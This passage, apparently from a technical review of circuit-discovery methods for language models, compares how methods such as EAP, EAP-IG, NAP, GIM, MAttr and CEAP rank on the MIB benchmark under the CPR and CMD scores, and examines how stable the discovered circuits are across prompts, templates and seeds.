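NAP-IG's lead on multiple choice in Llama does not carry over to ARC Easy, which also has four labelled options. It scores 0.26 there, the same as random circuits. The full model alone contributes 0.25 of that score, so NAP-IG's circuits must recover almost nothing even at half the model's edges. In Gemma, NAP-IG scores 1.71 on multiple choice and 1.53 on ARC Easy, about as good as EAP-IG-inputs on both. Its success on multiple choice in Llama is therefore specific to that task and model, and does not justify recommending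 node methods for multiple-choice questions in general.

### Rank correlations between tasks in Llama

Seven non-random methods have scores for Llama. Their ranks on three tasks are below, in the order of IOI.

| Method | IOI | Multiple choice | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| EAP, average activations | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| EAP | 4 | 4 | 2 |
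| NAP-IG | 5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| NAP | 6 | 2 | 6.5 |
| IFR | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Seven methods form 21 pairs. To get Kendall's tau between IOI and multiple choice, take each method in turn and count how many of the methods below it also rank lower on multiple choice. From the top, the counts are 4, 2, 0, 1, 2 and 1, which makes 10 concordant pairs and leaves 11 discordant ones:

$$\tau = \frac{10-11}{21} = -0.05$$

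Knowing how the seven methods rank on IOI therefore tells you next to nothing about how they rank on multiple choice. For ARC Easy, the counts are 6, 4, 2, 3, 0 and 0, or 15 concordant pairs. Five are discordant, and the tie between NAP and NAP-IG counts for neither side:

$$\tau = \frac{15-5}{21} = 0.48$$

The same calculation for all ten pairs of tasks gives this table.

| | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
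|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Arithmetic | | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Multiple choice | | | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ARC Easy | | | | 0.57 |

None of the four correlations for multiple choice is above zero, while the other tasks agree moderately with one another. The two node methods cause most of this difference. Without them, the other five methods rank in the same order on multiple choice and ARC Easy (a tau of 1), and the correlation between IOI and multiple choice rises from −0.05 to 0.40.

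The correlation therefore depends on which methods a researcher includes, a choice unrelated to the tasks. With edge methods alone, the rankings on multiple choice and ARC Easy agree perfectly. Adding two closely related node methods, whose ranks shift together between the tasks, lowers the correlation to zero.

### The same comparison with CMD

The picture changes again with CMD, where lower is better. These are the scores for the same seven methods in Llama.

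| Method | IOI | Multiple choice | ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| NAP-IG | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| NAP | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| IFR | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Of the 21 pairs of methods, 17 are in the same order on IOI and multiple choice, three are tied on IOI, and only NAP and NAP-IG switch order. Tau is therefore 16/21, or 0.76, compared with −0.05 for CPR. The ties come from rounding to two decimals, and even if all three pairs were in opposite orders before rounding, tau would still be 0.62. Between IOI and ARC Easy, tau is 0.57, close to the 0.48 for CPR.

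With CPR, multiple choice looks like the task that changes the ranking of methods, but with CMD its ranking agrees with IOI's more closely than ARC Easy's does. The models, tasks, methods and corrupted prompts are the same in both cases, so any statement about how much rankings depend on the task needs to specify the score.

NAP-IG ranks first on multiple choice in Llama because its circuits exaggerate the behaviour. Their logit difference, measured from the empty circuit, averages 1.87 times the full model's. CMD penalises this exaggeration, and the node methods rank below all four versions of EAP on both tasks.

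### One task in four models

IOI allows the reverse comparison, in which the model changes while the task and the corruption rule stay fixed. Using CPR and the same seven methods, the rankings in GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama agree fairly well, with taus of 0.62 to 0.71. Qwen's ranking agrees less with the other three, with taus of 0.19 to 0.38. The average tau is 0.48 over the six pairs of models, compared with 0.30 over the ten pairs of tasks in Llama. Changing only the model therefore still reduces agreement considerably.

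The effect of changing the task also depends on the model. The correlation between IOI and multiple choice is −0.05 in both Llama and Qwen, but 0.62 in Gemma. Someone who tested only Gemma could reasonably conclude that the choice between these two tasks hardly matters.

The clearest reversal between models concerns the activations that EAP uses as replacements during the search.

| EAP on IOI | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
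|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR, corrupted prompts | **1.20** | 0.26 | **1.29** | 0.85 |
| CPR, average activations | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.68 | **0.98** |
| CMD, corrupted prompts | **0.03** | **0.15** | **0.06** | **0.01** |
| CMD, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that circuits found with corrupted prompts generally do better, which they expected because the search then resembles the test. This holds for every task-model pair on CMD, and for the seven pairs outside IOI on CPR. For IOI on CPR, corrupted prompts give better circuits in GPT-2 and Gemma, but averages give better ones in Qwen and Llama.

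EAP's CPR score of 0.26 in Qwen is slightly worse than random, but its CMD is a respectable 0.15, which means that the faithfulness curve averages at least 0.85. The signs of the edge scores affect only the choice of CPR circuits, so EAP seems to find edges that matter in Qwen but get many of their signs wrong. EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.63 on the same task and model, so EAP probably makes these errors because it relies on the slope at the clean prompt.

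### Fifty questions and a second test set

The multiple-choice test has 50 questions, and the IOI test has 1,000 sentences. If individual prompts were equally variable in both, the multiple-choice average would have about 4.5 times the standard error of the IOI average, since standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. This noise alone might explain why the multiple-choice results differ from those of the other tasks.

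Mueller and colleagues also scored the methods on a private test set, hidden from people who submit circuits, and the results make noise an unlikely explanation for the disagreement between tasks. On multiple choice, every method except EAP-IG-inputs has a private CPR within 0.06 of its public one in all three models. In Llama, NAP-IG scores 1.84 on the private set and 1.87 on the public set, while NAP scores 1.69 on both. The correlation between IOI and multiple choice in Llama is −0.14 on the private set, so the disagreement remains.

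The scores for EAP-IG-inputs change much more, from 1.16 in public to 1.61 in private for Qwen, and from 1.64 to 1.05 for Gemma. No other method shifts like this, so a misplaced entry in the published table is a more likely explanation than chance differences in the questions. If the numbers are right, EAP-IG-inputs, which has the best average, falls from second to fifth among the seven methods in Gemma.

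Scores on ARC Challenge, which has 586 questions in each set, are less stable than scores on multiple choice, which has 50. CPR drops from 0.98 to 0.31 for EAP-IG-inputs and from 0.82 to 0.26 for EAP, while IFR rises from 0.24 to 0.47 and goes from last place to first. The CMD scores for the versions of EAP barely change. A difference between the two samples of questions should have changed both scores, so the private CPR column for ARC Challenge may contain an error as well. EAP-IG-activations shows the same pattern on ARC Easy in Llama, where its CPR is 0.71 on one set and 0.27 on the other, but its CMD is 0.30 on both. I would put little weight on any ranking that depends on the ARC scores in Llama.

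### Ensembles, edge selection and path scoring

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a shared task, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Arad and colleagues report each team's best results, but only three cells have scores from all three teams.

| Entry | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ensemble | **2.43** | **1.88** | 1.19 |
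| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | **1.88** | 0.79 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, public test | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, private test | 1.89 | 1.73 | **1.61** |

The ensembles come from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang et al., 2025). The parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG-inputs scores to initialize the mask that Edge Pruning trains. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores, and it does at least as well as the other two ensembles in each of the three cells. The parallel ensemble ties for first on IOI in Qwen but does worse than EAP-IG-inputs alone on multiple choice in the same model.

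A second team kept the scoring method but changed how to pick edges from the scores. They had noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, so they drew repeated samples from the training prompts (bootstrapping), rescored the edges on each sample and discarded those whose sign kept changing. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. They also replaced the usual greedy construction with integer programming, which searches for the best set of edges under a size limit.

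On multiple choice in Llama, edge selection improved CPR to 1.22, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs on the public test. However, its CMD was much worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14.

The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output, because patching a single edge affects every path that runs through it. Path scoring got 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.35 in Qwen, where random circuits get 0.28. Its CMD rose from 0.02 in GPT-2 to 0.57 in Qwen. Exact edge patching has a similar but milder problem in Qwen. Both methods would have looked excellent if tested only on IOI in GPT-2, the usual task and model.

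Arad and colleagues conclude that "there is no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. Their comparison with older methods needs some care because they describe all the scores as private-test results, but the rows for the older methods repeat the public scores of Mueller and colleagues. Edge selection beats the public scores of EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. Against the private scores, it ties in GPT-2, loses by 0.02 in both Qwen and Gemma, and wins only in Llama, by 2.39 to 2.04.

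### Correcting the gradients

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's formula but computes the slope differently. Its method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), addresses a fault in how gradients pass through attention. An attention head turns its raw scores into weights that sum to 1. If two positions carry the same information and one score drops, the other position takes over the weight and the output stays the same, so each position looks unimportant when tested alone.

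In symbols, let $a_j$ be the raw score for position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the slope of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and slopes of 1, 1 and 0. For the first position, the second contributes nothing to the sum because their slopes are equal, and the third contributes almost nothing because its weight is so small. Its gradient is therefore close to 0, although suppressing both of the first two positions would change the output completely. GIM flattens the weights when it computes gradients. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the first position's gradient rises to 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08.

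GIM makes two further changes. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as a constant, because the layer would otherwise compensate for a missing component by amplifying the rest. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if the input is 3 and the model multiplies 4 × 3 by 5 × 3, the product is 180. Setting the input to 0 reduces the product to 0, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360.

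| Cell | GIM, CPR | Gain over EAP-IG-inputs | GIM, CMD | EAP-IG-inputs, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.24 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 2.02 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma | 3.54 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama | 2.54 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 1.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 2.47 | 1.31 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 2.52 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
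| Multiple choice, Llama | 1.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma | 2.36 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC Easy, Llama | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

GIM has a higher CPR than EAP-IG-inputs in all 11 cells. The gain is 10–24% on IOI and arithmetic and 34–113% on the tasks with labelled options. Edin and colleagues write that the improvements are especially large on tasks that need multi-step reasoning, such as arithmetic and ARC. The gains on ARC are consistent with this, but arithmetic has the smallest gain in the table.

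The GIM paper's tables also omit the node methods. GIM beats the gradient-based methods listed there in every cell, but on multiple choice in Llama, NAP (1.69) and NAP-IG (1.87) both score higher than GIM. On CMD, however, GIM beats EAP-IG-inputs in three cells, ties in four and loses in four.

Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it selects edges by absolute score. They argue that a good method should recognise components that work against the right answer, but under CMD these components enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. The objection is fair if the aim is to find what supports a behaviour, but weaker if the aim is to reproduce everything the model does, since a circuit without the opposing components isn't a faithful copy of the model either.

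RelP, another method that changes the rules for computing gradients, has results for the opposite score, CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that in Llama, averaged over three seeds, RelP has the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second-best on the other two.

### Training directly on the benchmark's score

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest CPR scores of 2026. Its method, MAttr, learns one score per component or edge. At each training step, it draws a circuit size at random, turns the scores into a soft mask of that size, and blends everything outside the mask with corrupted activations. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. Because the size varies, each training run produces one ordering that has to work for circuits of every size.

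In September 2026, MAttr was first on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It came first on every task in every model, which no method in the original benchmark had done, and its lead over the second-best entry in each case ranged from 46% to 343%.

MAttr's objective explains much of this. The method draws circuit sizes evenly from the whole range and maximises the average logit difference, which is almost the same quantity as the area under the faithfulness curve, the score used to rank it. This is a legitimate way to build a method, and Arora and colleagues present the freedom to choose an objective as an advantage. But an average of 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the full model's preference more than fivefold on average, and it is hard to see them as descriptions of how the model normally behaves.

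Because CPR has no upper limit and favours large circuits, Arora and colleagues also introduced compactness, which measures how often a circuit rates the right answer above the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, MAttr beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the kind of component. The methods' scores are much closer together than they are on CPR.

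*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) examined the lead under CMD by scoring the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released against those from its own method, JuntaLearner. Like MAttr, JuntaLearner trains a ranking. But MAttr patches everything outside the candidate circuit, while JuntaLearner patches sets of components inside it and rewards sets whose removal hurts the model. The comparison has 12 cells because it counts addition and subtraction separately.

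MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exaggerated the model's behaviour. Summed over the 12 cells, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, which means average CMDs of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge circuits in the original benchmark had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75, so MAttr did worse on this measure than random circuits did there.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also used a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and emphasises small circuits, and MAttr did best on it. JuntaLearner did best on necessity (how much performance the model loses without the circuit) and specificity (how little that removal damages other tasks). They ran JuntaLearner only once on the benchmark, without tuning, which may understate its results. Each method tends to do best on tests that resemble its own training.

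The same pattern appears in their separate tests on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1 8B, with five tasks per model. MAttr beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in eight of the 15 model-task pairs but lost on necessity in 12 and on specificity in 13, so a single faithfulness score would have made the two look equal.

### The case for progress and the differences that hold in every cell

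Mueller and colleagues write on the benchmark's web page that their findings increase their confidence "that there has been real progress in the field." They argue that the benchmark separates methods clearly and that newer ideas mostly outperform older ones. Averaging gradients along a path works better than using a single gradient, and scoring edges works better than scoring nodes. The choice of tasks strengthens the argument, because methods developed on familiar tasks could have failed on multiple choice and ARC.

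The later CPR results further support the rankings. Public-test CPR rises from EAP (2023) to EAP-IG-inputs (2024) to GIM (2025) in all 11 cells, with averages of 0.93, 1.56 and 2.13. This would be very surprising if the rankings were only an accident of the tasks.

On CMD, the averages for the same three methods are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. The differences are small partly because EAP was already close to perfect in some cells, such as IOI and arithmetic in Llama. But on ARC Challenge, where EAP had a CMD of 0.18, EAP-IG-inputs did worse, with 0.22. Since 2023, methods have improved mostly at finding components that promote the right answer, and much less at matching the model's behaviour.

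The table counts the cells in which the first method of each pair wins, ties or loses on the public test.

| Pair | CPR: wins, ties, losses | CMD: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs against IFR | 11, 0, 0 | 11, 0, 0 |
| EAP-IG-inputs against EAP | 11, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 3 |
| GIM against EAP-IG-inputs | 11, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 4 |
| EAP-IG-inputs against EAP-IG-activations | 9, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
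| EAP-IG-inputs against NAP-IG | 8, 1, 2 | 11, 0, 0 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts against EAP with averages | 9, 0, 2 | 11, 0, 0 |

Of these six differences, only the lead of EAP-IG-inputs over IFR holds in every cell on both scores. EAP-IG-activations and GIM also beat IFR in every cell, and all three beat random circuits in every cell. IFR is the only method here that uses neither interventions nor gradients. The best-supported result in the circuit track is therefore that methods based on how the model responds to changes find better circuits than a method based on the similarity of vectors. On the private test, however, IFR has the higher CPR on ARC Challenge, in the column that may contain an error.

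Four of the other five differences hold in every cell, but each on only one score. Path averaging and GIM's corrections raise CPR, while scoring edges and searching with corrupted prompts lower CMD. A researcher who knows which score suits their purpose can rely on these results for the benchmark's tasks and models. The fifth difference, between EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, is not consistent on either score, since each method does better in some cells on CPR and in some on CMD.

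## Repeating the search on new prompts, wordings and seeds

Rerunning a circuit search on new prompts often produces a different circuit, even with the same method, model, task and corruption rule. Every comparison of methods contains some of this variation, and if it is large enough, two methods could swap ranks between tasks by chance. Most studies of this variation compare the circuits' edges, but rankings depend on the scores, which can behave quite differently.

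### One hundred resamples of the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that could express a task, and researchers estimate that average from a sample. To measure how much these estimates vary, they ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. One experiment used 100 bootstrap datasets, made by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. A second used newly generated datasets, and a third used paraphrased prompts.

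The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
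| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The overall averages are 0.561 for bootstrapping, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. These averages cover different cells because there are no paraphrases for subject-verb agreement. On the five cells that all three experiments share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is less impressive because the circuit there seems to consist of a single edge.

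Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, which is surprising. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, since the variance of the difference between their averages is roughly $2\sigma^2/n$ in both cases. So the first two columns of overlaps should be close, but they are far apart. On IOI in Llama, the error also falls from 0.66 to 0.15, which resampling alone can't explain. The original and new datasets probably differ in size or content as well, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 doesn't isolate the effect of resampling.

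### Edges near the cut-off

Edge scores vary so much from prompt to prompt, especially with EAP, that Méloux and colleagues infer that a finite sample is an unreliable basis for identifying a circuit. But circuit methods average over many prompts, which removes most of this noise. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the standard error of their average is 10% of the mean with 100 prompts and about 3% with 1,000. An edge with a large effect will stand out in almost any sample.

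The circuit changes between samples of prompts because of edges near the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.098. If each edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.014, and the weaker edge has the higher measured average in about 44% of samples. Swapping such edges lowers the Jaccard index but probably has little effect on the circuit's score, because their effects are nearly equal.

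Some evidence fits this picture of a stable core with a changing fringe. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small by varying several search settings at once. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. However, the overlaps between bootstrapped circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values. This could mean the method switches between distinct circuits, but a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

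### Variants of EAP with almost no edges in common

Changing the version of EAP can change the circuit more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the same data in the instruction-tuned Llama. On greater-than, EAP-IG-inputs with average activations as replacements found 28 edges and had an error of 0.19. When they took the replacements from corrupted prompts and used the median of the scores across prompts instead of the sum, the method found 10 edges and had an error of 0.20. The two circuits share three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't have an index above 0.36.

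On IOI, a variant that averages the slopes at only the clean and corrupted prompts found nine edges. One of them was also in the six-edge reference circuit, which gives an index of 0.071.

These results are weak evidence that several different explanations work equally well, because all seven IOI circuits have errors between 0.69 and 0.82 and so disagree with the full model on most prompts. On greater-than, five of the seven circuits have the same error and the same KL divergence to two digits, although they range from 10 to 23 edges. Perhaps circuits this small leave the output almost as it would be with no circuit. In the base Llama, a seven-edge circuit for IOI had an error of 0.65 and a 448-edge circuit had an error of 0.59, which also suggests that the scores are not very informative about these circuits.

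In the same comparison, two configurations found the same six edges on IOI but had errors of 0.69 and 0.82. One used corrupted prompts for its replacements and the other used averages at each position. Each presumably used the same replacements in the test as in the search.

### A more stable version of EAP-IG

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation under resampling to the way EAP-IG weights its slopes. Every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt gets the same weight, even if the activation barely moves in one step and jumps in the next. Their own method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change in the activation during that step:

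$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} s_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} s_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here $a^k$ is one component of the activation after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $s_k$ is the slope of the output with respect to that component. An edge's score is the sum over its components.

An example adapted from their proof has two edges and three steps. Each entry gives the change in the activation times the slope.

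| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3 × 1 | 1 × 0 | 1/3 × 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge B | 1 × 1/3 | 1 × 1/3 | 1 × 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Edge A's activation changes mostly in the second step, where the output doesn't respond to it. EAP-IG doesn't account for this timing because it multiplies the total change (5/3) by the average slope (2/3). This gives A a score of 1.11 and ranks it above B, although B has the larger effect.

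Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly if the output is a sum of separate branches, and that the score behind EAP-IG does not always do so. Transformers meet this condition only approximately, because later layers combine the branches in nonlinear ways. The theorem is also about the order of true effects and does not account for sampling noise. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CEAP finds more stable circuits.

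They tested CEAP and EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each sample, and compared the six pairs of circuits. They treated each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other as much as EAP-IG's or more.

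Neither CEAP nor EAP-IG consistently found more faithful circuits. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP needed fewer edges for a faithful circuit on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results on IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges along a path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. Once the test corrupts everything outside the circuit, the activations no longer follow that path, which may hide any advantage. CEAP ranks above EAP-IG on stability, but a researcher can infer little from this about which method will find the more faithful circuit.

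### Sentence patterns with separate circuits

Wu and colleagues then searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the same task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fall into two groups. Circuits overlap substantially within a group but share almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues report that different templates also activate different circuits on the IOI and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

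The agreement templates also differ in how far the verb is from the word it has to agree with. After "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with the last word, which the corrupted prompt changes. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", it has to agree with the second word, which is the main word that the corrupted prompt changes, so the model has to carry information about that word across several positions. Patching should pick out different edges for the two templates, which may be what separates the two groups.

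Small code models show the same dependence on templates in a weaker form. Across two Python tasks and a dozen models, the average overlap between circuits from different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges, and two random circuits of that size would have a much lower overlap of about 0.03. Training with fewer nonzero weights increased the overlap between templates, but it also increased the overlap between different tasks, so the increase doesn't show that the model had merged its circuits for one task.

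Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because anyone can write new templates. They also conclude that researchers can't reliably predict what effect intervening on a circuit will have on an unseen template. Their direct evidence for the second claim is one pair of prompts. The scores below are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

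| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges but share few of them (Jaccard index 0.13). The circuit from the second prompt still works fairly well on the first. The circuit from the first prompt fails on the second, with a negative score that Wu and colleagues interpret as a push in the wrong direction. But the corrupted version of the second prompt ends in "parents" and calls for a plural verb. A circuit that had no effect would therefore reproduce the corrupted output, which probably has a negative score too. Without the corrupted prompt's score, we can't tell whether the circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction or has no effect.

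### Different edges with the same behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. Every prompt in their copying task consists of five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word appears in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, drawing new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

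The table shows the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last column compares a circuit's accuracy on another draw from its own band with its accuracy on the draw used to find it.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy ratio, new draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
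| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

Repeating the search within one band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit performed equally well on new draws. This is the clearest available example of scores staying stable while the circuit changes from one search to the next.

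Makou and colleagues also tested whether the edges found in only one band have an effect specific to that band. They started with the core of edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, whereas adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. In every model except the smallest, a larger core, made up of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

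The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of edges in circuits for rare words. To check that their method can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and their method found differences in both edges and behaviour.

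### What the template and copying results can settle

Both studies find that circuits change with the prompts, but they interpret this differently. Wu and colleagues infer from the low overlap that models use redundant algorithms for different templates. Makou and colleagues argue that structural differences are not enough evidence for different mechanisms, and that researchers have to test each circuit on the other condition. By this standard, the overlaps in GPT-2 small do not show whether the model uses different algorithms. The single pair of prompts adds little evidence, because one circuit transferred and the other did not.

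The copying results don't refute the claim about templates, because Makou and colleagues kept the format fixed and changed only the words. They also ran a smaller test on subject-verb agreement, using a single six-word pattern, and again found different edges that transferred well. Unlike a change in word frequency, a change of template can alter the relevant word's position and what the model has to do with it. Running their transfer tests on the agreement templates would address this conflict directly.

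The high overlap between paraphrases in the first table is also compatible with the almost separate circuits of the template study. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that each averaged over a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If half of a dataset's prompts rely on one set of edges and half on another, a circuit built from the averages will contain edges from both sets, and so will the circuit from another dataset with the same mixture. The two circuits can then be nearly identical, even though neither describes how the model handles any one prompt.

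### Forty seeds on image models

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, present a procedure to make the output of any circuit method more stable. It deletes a random part of the dataset, runs the method on the rest, repeats this 1,000 times, and keeps only the components that appear in nearly all the runs. For images, they required more than 95% of runs and deleted each image with probability 0.6. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep or reject a component then stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces one image. Components without a clear decision stay out of the circuit.

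When the whole procedure was repeated with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the average overlap between two circuits for the same class was 0.973. It stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes.

These seeds change only which images the procedure deletes, not the image set or the trained model. Each component's frequency comes from 1,000 runs, so near the 95% cut-off its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1000), or 0.7 percentage points. Only components within a point or two of the cut-off are likely to change between seeds, so the overlap should be close to 1. It isn't comparable to the 0.561 for EAP-IG, where each run used a different sample of prompts. A more demanding test repeated the search on photographs from other collections. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than uncertified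 ones did, although both varied a great deal on one of the collections.

The seed test does not include language models, but Anani and colleagues also applied their procedure to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% on IOI, and with 1% instead of 4% on greater-than. For greater-than, each run deleted each of 100 prompts with a probability of 0.99, so the average run used one prompt and about 37% of runs should have had none. An edge could therefore appear in the required 90% of runs only if the method also returns edges for an empty dataset, so the guarantee depends on how the software handles that case.

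Keeping only recurring edges seems to help in other settings too. When Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least two of their three draws, accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The edge-selection entry in the 2025 shared task also used resampling to discard unreliable edges. If a comparison applies this filtering to only one method, part of that method's lead may come from the added averaging.

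### Stable nodes and unstable edges

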